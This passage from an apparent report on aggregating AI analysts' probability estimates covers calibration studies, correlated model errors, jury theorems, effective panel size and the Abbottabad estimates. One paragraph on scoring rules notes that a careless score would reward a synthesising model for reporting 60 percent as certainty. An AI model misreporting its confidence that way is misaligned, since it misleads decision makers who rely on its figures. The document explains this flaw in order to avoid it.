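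Officials were less willing to act when they read that the analysts disagreed significantly. Their support also depended on the likelihood and on the prospect of new information, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Disagreement most affected whether officials wanted to gather more information first, which they rated on a seven-point scale.

| Average support for gathering more information first | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
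|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the estimate could change, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it was unlikely to change, disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.70 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, in which officials first ask whether they would learn anything by waiting and, if not, still hesitate to act while the analysts disagree. A less charitable reading is that disagreement made officials want to wait even though they had just read that waiting probably wouldn't help. But they may have had good reason to doubt this. If analysts disagree significantly, at least some of them are probably wrong, and comparing their reasoning might change the estimate even without new evidence.

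The officials couldn't check, because the scenarios left out how far apart the analysts were and what they disagreed about. Someone reading a report on an AI panel that mentioned only "significant disagreement" couldn't check either. The researchers also warn against using the size of these effects as a guide to real decisions, which involve many other pressures.

In a second experiment, 1,000 untrained people recruited online estimated the chances of political events and rated their confidence on each of the three components. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, participants tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little expectation of changing their minds, but also a lot of room for reasonable disagreement. This suggests that people can tell the components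 apart without training, although it doesn't show that their ratings were right.

### What a model means by "confidence"

Research on AI models mostly uses "confidence" to mean the likelihood that an answer is correct. In a prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model has to rate how likely its earlier answer is to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If one analyst in the supplier example writes "compromised, 88 percent confident" and another writes "not compromised, 88 percent confident", their estimates of the probability of compromise are 88 and 12 percent. A synthesiser that copied both figures into a column headed "confidence" would make the two opposed analysts look identical, and the reader still wouldn't know what either had based its answer on.

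The three components can apply to AI analysts, and a designer can test some of them more directly than with people. The designer can roughly gauge how much an estimate depends on the evidence by running the model again without the case file. If the answer stays about the same, the file probably contributed little, though it may have confirmed the answer the model gives without it. To test responsiveness, the designer can ask the model which missing record would change its estimate, then supply that record if it exists and check whether the estimate changes. More reasoning time may correct a mistake, but it doesn't provide the information in a missing record.

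An analyst working alone can only guess at the range of opinion on the panel, because it hasn't seen the other answers. The synthesiser has all the answers, so it has to report the range.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

An analyst's percentages can be accurate in two ways. The analyst is well calibrated if the things it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher percentages to its right answers than to its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A model that is right on 70 percent of questions and always answers "70 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages are useless for finding its mistakes.

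ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had almost the opposite problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to pick open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that passed the researchers' checks, its average stated chance of success was 62 percent, which implied about 54 solutions. It solved nine, a remarkable result in mathematics but far fewer than its probabilities implied. The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75 percent and only 5 of the other 70. Because it chose the problems itself, the list probably favoured those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Predicting whether one can solve a problem is also a different task from judging a finished answer.

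The gap is smaller on ordinary test questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most now a year or more old, on several sets of questions. Their confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a set margin. When the margin was one year, their estimates averaged 34 percent, but the true probability, taken from US life tables, was under 10 percent. Because the error varies with the difficulty of the question, it is difficult to correct a model's figures with a simple adjustment. A designer who learned from easy questions that a model was too cautious, and raised its estimates, would make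 them worse on hard ones.

Models also differ a great deal from one another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about as well as the one human tester, who had internet access. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four agents made similar match predictions but differed sharply in calibration. A synthesiser shouldn't assume that "80 percent" is equally reliable from every analyst on a panel.

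A model can also give a precise figure when it has almost no information about the case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, without background material or search. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models, the latest of them Sonnet 4.6, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The models had some useful information, but much of each estimate may have been little better than a general base rate. Search would probably have helped, but a reader who saw only "37 percent" couldn't tell whether the model had searched.

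A model's internal activity may contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated figures to match the internal signal cut calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. Customers of the large AI companies generally don't have the access to model internals that this requires, but they can record each model's estimates on similar questions and check them against what happened. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task.

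### How readers use it

People can learn to correct for an overconfident model with enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI's answer was right. The only useful clue was its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers, but only 19 percent by the last ten rounds. Learning was harder when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44 percent of participants never really learned that pattern.

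These participants learned immediately whether each judgement was correct, but a company deciding whether to disconnect a supplier gets one case and may not find out for months whether the analysts were right. So it is safer to correct the figures before the company sees them.

Confidence can influence readers even when it isn't informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.6. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. An analyst may therefore seem better supported just because it writes more.

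The standard confidence levels are easy to misread. Misty Duke's *Probability and confidence* (2023) tested several ways of reporting likelihood and confidence in accounts of military operations. Adding numerical ranges helped people interpret the probability words but not the confidence levels. In an experiment with 510 people, explaining where the analyst's uncertainty came from made their support for the operations correspond better to the stated confidence. This fits the War College results, in which officials responded without any training to short descriptions of the evidence and the disagreement.

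Research on AI advice supports the same conclusion. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, concludes that users benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. It cautions that nobody yet knows how professional analysts use such information from AI models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

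### One label for a whole panel

On a panel, uncertainty can come from limited evidence, disagreement among the analysts, or both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement (low, medium or high). Overall confidence rises with both. If a report gives only the overall level, readers can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the evidence and how much from disagreement.

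Suppose two panels examine the supplier question. In the first panel, nobody has the supplier's update logs, so the analysts rely on how often intruders get in through suppliers and answer 45, 50, 50 and 55 percent. In the second, all four analysts have read the logs and answer 12, 18, 82 and 88 percent. Both panels average 50 percent, and a synthesiser could reasonably attach "low confidence" to either.

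| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 45, 50, 50, 55% | 12, 18, 82, 88% |
| Evidence | Limited | Robust |
| Agreement | High | Low |
| One-label report | 50%, low confidence | 50%, low confidence |
| Useful next step | Get the logs | Find out why the analysts read the logs differently |

The company cannot tell from the label which of these steps to take. More discussion among the first panel's analysts would achieve little, since none of them has seen the logs. The second company could waste a week collecting more logs of the same kind when the dispute is over how to read them. A label can also overstate confidence. If all four analysts on the first panel had answered 85 percent, still without seeing the logs, a synthesiser might report "high confidence" only because they agreed.

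The grid does not include responsiveness, which the company needs to know when deciding whether to wait. A few sentences can cover all three components. For the second panel, the synthesiser might write: "Estimates range from 12 to 88 percent. All four analysts read the update logs, but they disagree about whether the intruder's file came with the update or arrived later. The supplier can send its build records tomorrow, and they would probably settle this."

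## How much evidence is agreement or disagreement among AI models?

If 12 of 14 AI analysts agree, a decision maker can't tell from the count alone whether the matter is nearly settled. She also needs to know how often such analysts are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem, which applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and the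 majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right.

If three advisers are each independently right 70 percent of the time, all three are right on 34.3 percent of questions (0.7³), and exactly two are right on another 44.1 percent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. When advisers are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single adviser. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time, and adding more advisers of the same kind would lower that further.

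Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2016 working paper *Jury Theorems* argues that competence and independence are in tension. For example, if one analyst gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other analysts have probably done worse on it too, and their mistakes are not independent. Grouping questions by difficulty may restore independence within each group, but on the hardest questions the analysts may be wrong more often than right, and then a bigger panel does worse.

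### Why good panels split

Kazutoshi Sasahara, Aoi Naito and Fujie kept both of Condorcet's assumptions and asked how often a user would see the advisers disagree. They call a panel split if at least two advisers are on each side. A lone dissenter doesn't count, because a single adviser's mistake could account for it. Suppose there are *n* advisers (four or more), each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The panel fails to split only if all of them are right, all but one are right, only one is right, or none is. Subtracting the probabilities of those outcomes from 1 gives:

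P(split) = 1 − *p*ⁿ − *nqp*ⁿ⁻¹ − *npq*ⁿ⁻¹ − *q*ⁿ

If 20 advisers are each 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, all 20 are right 12 percent of the time and exactly 19 are right 27 percent of the time. At least two advisers disagree with the majority on about 61 percent of questions, yet the majority is right on more than 99.999 percent of all questions.

The 80 percent boundary comes from comparing how fast two probabilities shrink as the panel grows. In a large panel, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*).

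| Accuracy of each adviser | Near-unanimity multiplied by about | Wrong majority multiplied by about | Smallest panel in which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 32 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | none |

The two factors are equal at 80 percent, where *p* is four times *q*. Below that, near-unanimity disappears faster than error does. The majority can still be reliable when the panel splits. Fourteen advisers, each 70 percent accurate, split and still have a correct majority 89 percent of the time.

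The boundary would be hard to use as a setting in a real system because it depends on accuracy on the question at hand, and a designer usually knows only the average over many questions. If fourteen advisers are each 70 percent accurate on every question, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they are each 51 percent accurate on half the questions and 89 percent accurate on the other half, their average accuracy is still 70 percent, but their majority is right only 76 percent of the time.

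The margin of a vote is also evidence of whether the majority is right. Suppose the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand and each adviser is 70 percent accurate. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. In an 8 to 6 vote, six votes on each side cancel, so the result is as strong evidence as a 2 to 0 vote. The remaining two votes give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which makes the majority 84.5 percent likely to be right. After an 11 to 3 vote, the majority is 99.9 percent likely to be right. Before the votes were counted, the majority's chance of being right was 93.8 percent, so a user who trusts the panel less after a narrow vote may be reasoning correctly.

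Suppose 14 such analysts vote 8 to 6 that the supplier in the running example is sound. The likelihood of compromise is then 15.5 percent, below the 25 percent at which disconnecting becomes cheaper, so the company should stay connected even though six analysts disagree. But this calculation assumes the votes are independent. If the eight votes came from runs of one model and the six from runs of another, and each model always gives the same answer, there are really only two independent votes, one on each side. The likelihood is then 50 percent, and the company should disconnect.

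### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used published results for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and for 71 models on HELM, a Stanford testing project.

| Results from | Questions | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | If models chose among wrong answers at random |
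|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even models with nothing in common would tend to choose them. Why two models share a wrong answer hardly matters to a decision maker, because she can't tell from their agreement whether the answer is right. If she checked the facts only when two models disagreed, then at HELM's average rate she would miss 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

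When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. On HELM, sharing a developer raised this rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate more than 13 points higher than two average models. Buying models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

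It isn't clear why stronger models make more similar errors. They may get the easy questions right and miss only the same hard ones. Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this with models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93 percent of one set of comparisons, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models had done, the average correlation between leading models' errors stayed at about 0.47 on that set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty for weaker models therefore explains little of the overlap, although some questions may be hard only for strong models.

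To check whether training on human preferences was causing the correlated errors, they also gave three small models extra training of this kind. The models' errors became slightly less correlated. Overlap in the companies' training text remains a plausible cause, but this experiment doesn't test it.

A synthesiser can make the same mistakes as the panel. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A model settling a disagreement could favour the wrong side for the same reason.

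#### A vote on Colombian law

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can score lower than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. The majority vote scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

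Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to shared errors, but the vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7 percent, as much weight as the strongest. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. That is a fairly good result for someone who doesn't know which model is best for her question, though asking the best model alone would have worked better for someone who does.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infer that the panel collectively had the knowledge to answer them but that no voting rule could recover it. The figure doesn't support that inference, because if 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

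#### Averaging numerical estimates

Numerical answers could benefit more from being combined, because an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 with Fermi problems, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models and combined up to 30 runs of the same model.

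Combining 30 runs typically gave an error 1.7 percent smaller than a single run's. If the runs' errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. A model's runs on any one problem clustered around the same wrong figure, so combining them removed the scatter around that figure but not its distance from the truth. Letting the agents discuss their answers also cut the spread, by 93 percent, but left the shared error almost unchanged.

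All 15 models also tended to err in the same direction, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may be less biased. Even so, 30 closely matching estimates from one model show only that it is consistent.

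### The effective number of opinions

A simple formula, which statisticians have long used for survey samples, estimates how much information is lost when errors overlap. Let *n* be the number of analysts and *r* the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the analysts always fail together. Then:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from how much their average varies. If one vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between votes raises this to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by that amount. It can never exceed 1/*r*, however many analysts are on the panel, so at a correlation of 0.4 the limit is 2.5.

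*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the last four added only 0.2. The panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member scored 71.8 percent.

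| Panel | Answers (*n*) | Error correlation (*r*) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Runs of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Answers correlated as between different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

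These figures apply only to the tasks and models tested, and depend on what the panel is used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes for picking the right label, and between 2.3 and 3.8 people for estimating how a group of people would divide between the labels.

#### An agreement rate is not a correlation

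The relevant correlation is between the analysts' errors. Two competent analysts often agree because both are usually right, which is not a sign of a shared weakness. If two analysts each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, their agreement rate and their error correlation both depend on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

| Both wrong on | Agreement rate | Error correlation (*r*) | Effective number of ten such analysts |
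|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of questions | 82% | 0 | 10 |
| 5% of questions | 90% | 0.44 | 2 |
| 10% of questions | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Using the 82 percent agreement rate as *r* in the formula would reduce ten fully independent analysts to 1.2 effective opinions. In the table, raising the agreement rate by only 8 points reduces the panel from ten effective opinions to two. The 42 and 60 percent that Kim and colleagues measured aren't correlations either, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong.

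To calculate *r*, a designer needs questions with known answers. For each pair of analysts, she takes the share of questions on which both were wrong and subtracts the share expected by chance (1 percent in this example). She then divides the difference by √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two analysts' error rates. The average of the results over all pairs is *r*.

Correlation between repeated runs of one model can also be misleading. An accurate model that checks other models' answers will accept nearly all the right ones and reject nearly all the wrong ones, so its runs will match almost perfectly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. When it pooled right and wrong answers, two models that reason by default appeared to have much more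 correlated runs than the others, but the difference disappeared when it separated them.

#### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number doesn't predict a panel's accuracy. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes an artificial panel whose members all copy one common answer with probability *r* and otherwise vote independently. If the panel has 20 members, each 70 percent accurate, and *r* is 0.4, the effective number is 2.3, but the majority is right 86 percent of the time. Matching that accuracy would take between five and seven equally accurate independent advisers.

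In this panel, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a divided one. Twenty independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time almost never all agree, so a unanimous vote nearly always means that they copied, and then they are right only 70 percent of the time. When the vote is divided, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. Real panels don't seem to behave this way. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 91 percent of the unanimous items and, by the published totals, on 63 percent of the rest. But nine independent judges as accurate as those in the study would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous items, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared to be. The study counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

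Mixing models can raise the effective number without improving the vote. On one of their two sets, Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, and the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. On the other set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent.

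The evidence is also divided on whether to mix companies. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three models from Google (0.40). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. These are correlations of a hidden variable behind the errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula above. In the same study, a panel chosen for both accuracy and variety had a slightly lower error rate (16.3 percent) than a panel of the most accurate models (17.0 percent).

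Turkmen and colleagues also prove that adding members to a panel of equally correlated models cannot reduce its error rate below a certain level. At 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average in their medical test, even an infinitely large panel would be wrong about 13 percent of the time. Reducing the error further requires more accurate models or less correlated ones.

### What can a split reveal?

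A split can come from chance variation between runs, a lasting difference between models, the wording of the question or the evidence each analyst had. Repeating the question helps to distinguish the first two. Suppose two models each answer the supplier question many times, and half of all the answers are "compromised". Each model may give either answer half the time, or one may always answer "compromised" and the other always "sound". The tally is the same, but in the first case neither model has a settled answer, and in the second the company can ask what each model relies on.

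Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They calculate how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, then subtract how much the model's own answers differ from one another. The result is 0 for two wavering models, because each model's answers differ from one another as much as they differ from the other model's. It is at its maximum when two models are consistent but opposed.

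If each model is consistent, the fault may lie in the question. Manrique and colleagues examined the five Colombian law questions that all 15 models missed. One asked about a resolution that the models weren't given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. For the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none". Supplying the missing resolution might have helped with the first question, but adding a sixteenth model probably would not have. Defective questions can cause shared errors as well as disagreement, so a designer who looks for them only where models disagree will miss some.

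Differences in evidence are easier to find if each analyst lists what it read. In the earlier variation of the supplier example, only three of the four analysts had the supplier's latest update. The first step is to send the update to the fourth analyst and ask again. If the analysts still disagree once they all have the same material, they are interpreting it differently.

Both sides of a disagreement can also be right. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) compared models at translating software, where two different programs can do the same job. But when the developers tried a second model because of its cost, it disagreed with the first on one piece of code. This led them to a seriously wrong translation that had passed their checks. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as "strong evidence that something deserves a look". That seems right, as long as reviewers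 remain open to finding that nothing is wrong.

### How well does disagreement predict error?

The majority is less reliable on questions where the models disagree. The gap between 91 and 63 percent in Kohli's study is one example, and the Colombian law test is another. In that test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 percent of the time. On the remaining questions, the published scores imply that the majority was still right a little under 80 percent of the time.

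*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern in a task closer to office work. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 825 utterances into categories that experts had already assigned. The majority label was most accurate when all three models agreed, less accurate when two did, and least accurate when all three differed. The researchers had first tried to get different answers by having models imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing, but the answers barely varied. Answers varied much more between models from different companies than between the imitated experts, and also more than between models from one company. Several models are therefore probably more useful for finding difficult cases than one model playing several roles.

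Comparing models is most useful when a single model repeats the same wrong answer. Someone who checks a model only against its own runs will see no problem, because the runs agree. Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5 percent of answers on which five small models were most self-consistent. Among these, the wrong answers differed significantly more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. The comparison became less informative as a model's own answers varied more. It worked best for questions with one correct answer, such as factual questions, so it suits the supplier example better than it would a question of policy.

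A second model can also help detect wrong answers without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the second model rated each word. They compared this measure with the first model's own uncertainty, scoring each by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's measure averaged 0.73 and the first model's uncertainty averaged 0.59.

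A score of 0.73 is good enough to decide which answers to check first, but it still ranks about one such pair in four in the wrong order. Results also varied widely. With one pair of models, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. With another, on trivia questions that came with a reference text, the second model's surprise scored 0.69, lower than the first model's own uncertainty, which scored about 0.80. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first on the knowledge test, although a stronger one helped with trivia.

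The method requires access to the second model's word probabilities, which a company that buys AI as a service may not have. Such a company could instead ask the second model whether the answer is correct, but when Gorbett and Jana tried that on arithmetic problems, the model's replies were far less informative than its word probabilities.

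## Should a decision maker get one number or the full range?

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that when a panel disagrees about a likelihood, the decision maker should get one estimate rather than all of them. They base their argument on a 2011 disagreement among American officials over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

### The Abbottabad estimates

The CIA first told President Obama about the compound in September 2010, after following a suspected bin Laden courier there. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director at the time, lists what made it suspicious. The walls were 12 to 18 feet high, it had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish while their neighbours put theirs out for collection. The agency later learned that a family living there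 never went out, and that the family's size and the children's ages matched what analysts expected of bin Laden's family. But the case was circumstantial, because no source had seen him there and someone else, such as a drug dealer, might also have wanted high walls.

In the spring of 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes its figures for their estimates from the journalist Mark Bowden's book on the raid.

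| Source of the estimate | Likelihood that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95% |
| Most of the advisers | About 80% |
| Morell | 60% |
| The most doubtful | 40% or even 30% |

Accounts of the lowest estimate differ. In NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012), Bowden puts it at 20 percent. Admiral William McRaven, who planned the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that an outside review of the CIA's work arrived at "anywhere between 60% and 40%".

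Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". He told the meeting that the odds of bin Laden being in the compound were 50-50, "a flip of the coin", and that he couldn't base his decision on any greater certainty than that. He then authorised the raid, which found bin Laden there.

It isn't obvious what Obama meant by 50-50. Friedman and Zeckhauser take it as his estimate of the odds. The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama was only acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. Obama's later remarks fit either reading. A few days after the raid, he told CBS (2011) that it had been "a 55/45 situation" and that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. According to Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, Obama's memoir uses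 the phrase "50-50 call" for the final review of the options, where it seems to mean that the decision was close.

### Why a range implies one number

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument has five steps:

1. A person's belief about a yes-or-no question can always be expressed as a probability.
2. Someone who has several probability estimates, and no reason to trust one more than another, should treat each as equally likely to be the right one.
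3. The probability she should act on is then their average, or a weighted average if she trusts some more than others.
4. So anyone who chooses on the basis of a range is acting on a single number, whether or not she works it out.
5. The analysts are better placed than the decision maker to work it out, so they should.

They support the first step with a bet. Suppose you can choose between two ways to win the same prize. You win the first bet if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if you draw a red marble from an urn of 100 marbles, 30 of which are red. If you prefer the urn, you must think the leader has at most a 30 percent chance of falling. An experimenter could find your probability, however vague it felt to you, by changing the number of red marbles until you no longer cared which bet you got.

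One urn has 40 red marbles out of 100, and another has 80 out of 100. You pick an urn without knowing which it is and draw a marble. Your chance of drawing red is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80, or 60 percent. If you acted as though it were 50 percent, you would be treating the 40 percent urn as three times as likely as the other, even though you have no reason to. If you thought the higher figure was twice as credible, you could add a second urn with 80 red marbles, which would raise the chance to 67 percent.

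The supplier example gives the same result. The expected cost of staying connected, averaged across the four analysts' estimates, is 2.00 units, the same as the cost at their mean estimate of 50 percent. A company that has to choose immediately and trusts the four analysts equally loses nothing by using the mean.

Many people resist this conclusion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that most people would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture. They will pay extra for the known urn whether the prize is for red or black. That implies that red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible.

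Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that caution belongs in judging outcomes, such as how terrible a failed raid would be, and not in estimating probabilities. An analyst who adjusts probabilities out of caution has to lower them for good news, such as having found bin Laden, and raise them for bad news, such as a coming attack. McRaven's reaction to the outside review suggests that a range can easily encourage this kind of adjustment. His own estimate was at least 60%, and the range he heard, "between 60% and 40%", has a midpoint of 50%, but he remembers focusing on the 40% and thinking that the mission was off.

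An analyst can give a single likelihood without predicting a single outcome, but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) show in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* how a careless scoring system can turn one into the other. Suppose an analyst thinks a ruler has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 60 percent, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If she claims to be certain that he will survive, it is 0.60. A company that scored its synthesiser this way would reward it for reporting 60 percent as 100 percent. The Brier score avoids this flaw because the honest answer has a lower expected penalty, 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the certain one.

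### Pooling the four estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser average the figures 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent and get 69. They suggest that Obama's 50 was too low, either because he gave the doubters too much weight or because people tend to fall back on 50-50 when a question is complicated. If Kay is right about what Obama meant, there is no such error to explain. The average also gives the four figures equal weight, even though most people in the room were at about 80, so an average over people would probably have been higher.

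Besides the plain average, another reasonable and common way to pool probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 to 1 | −0.41 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
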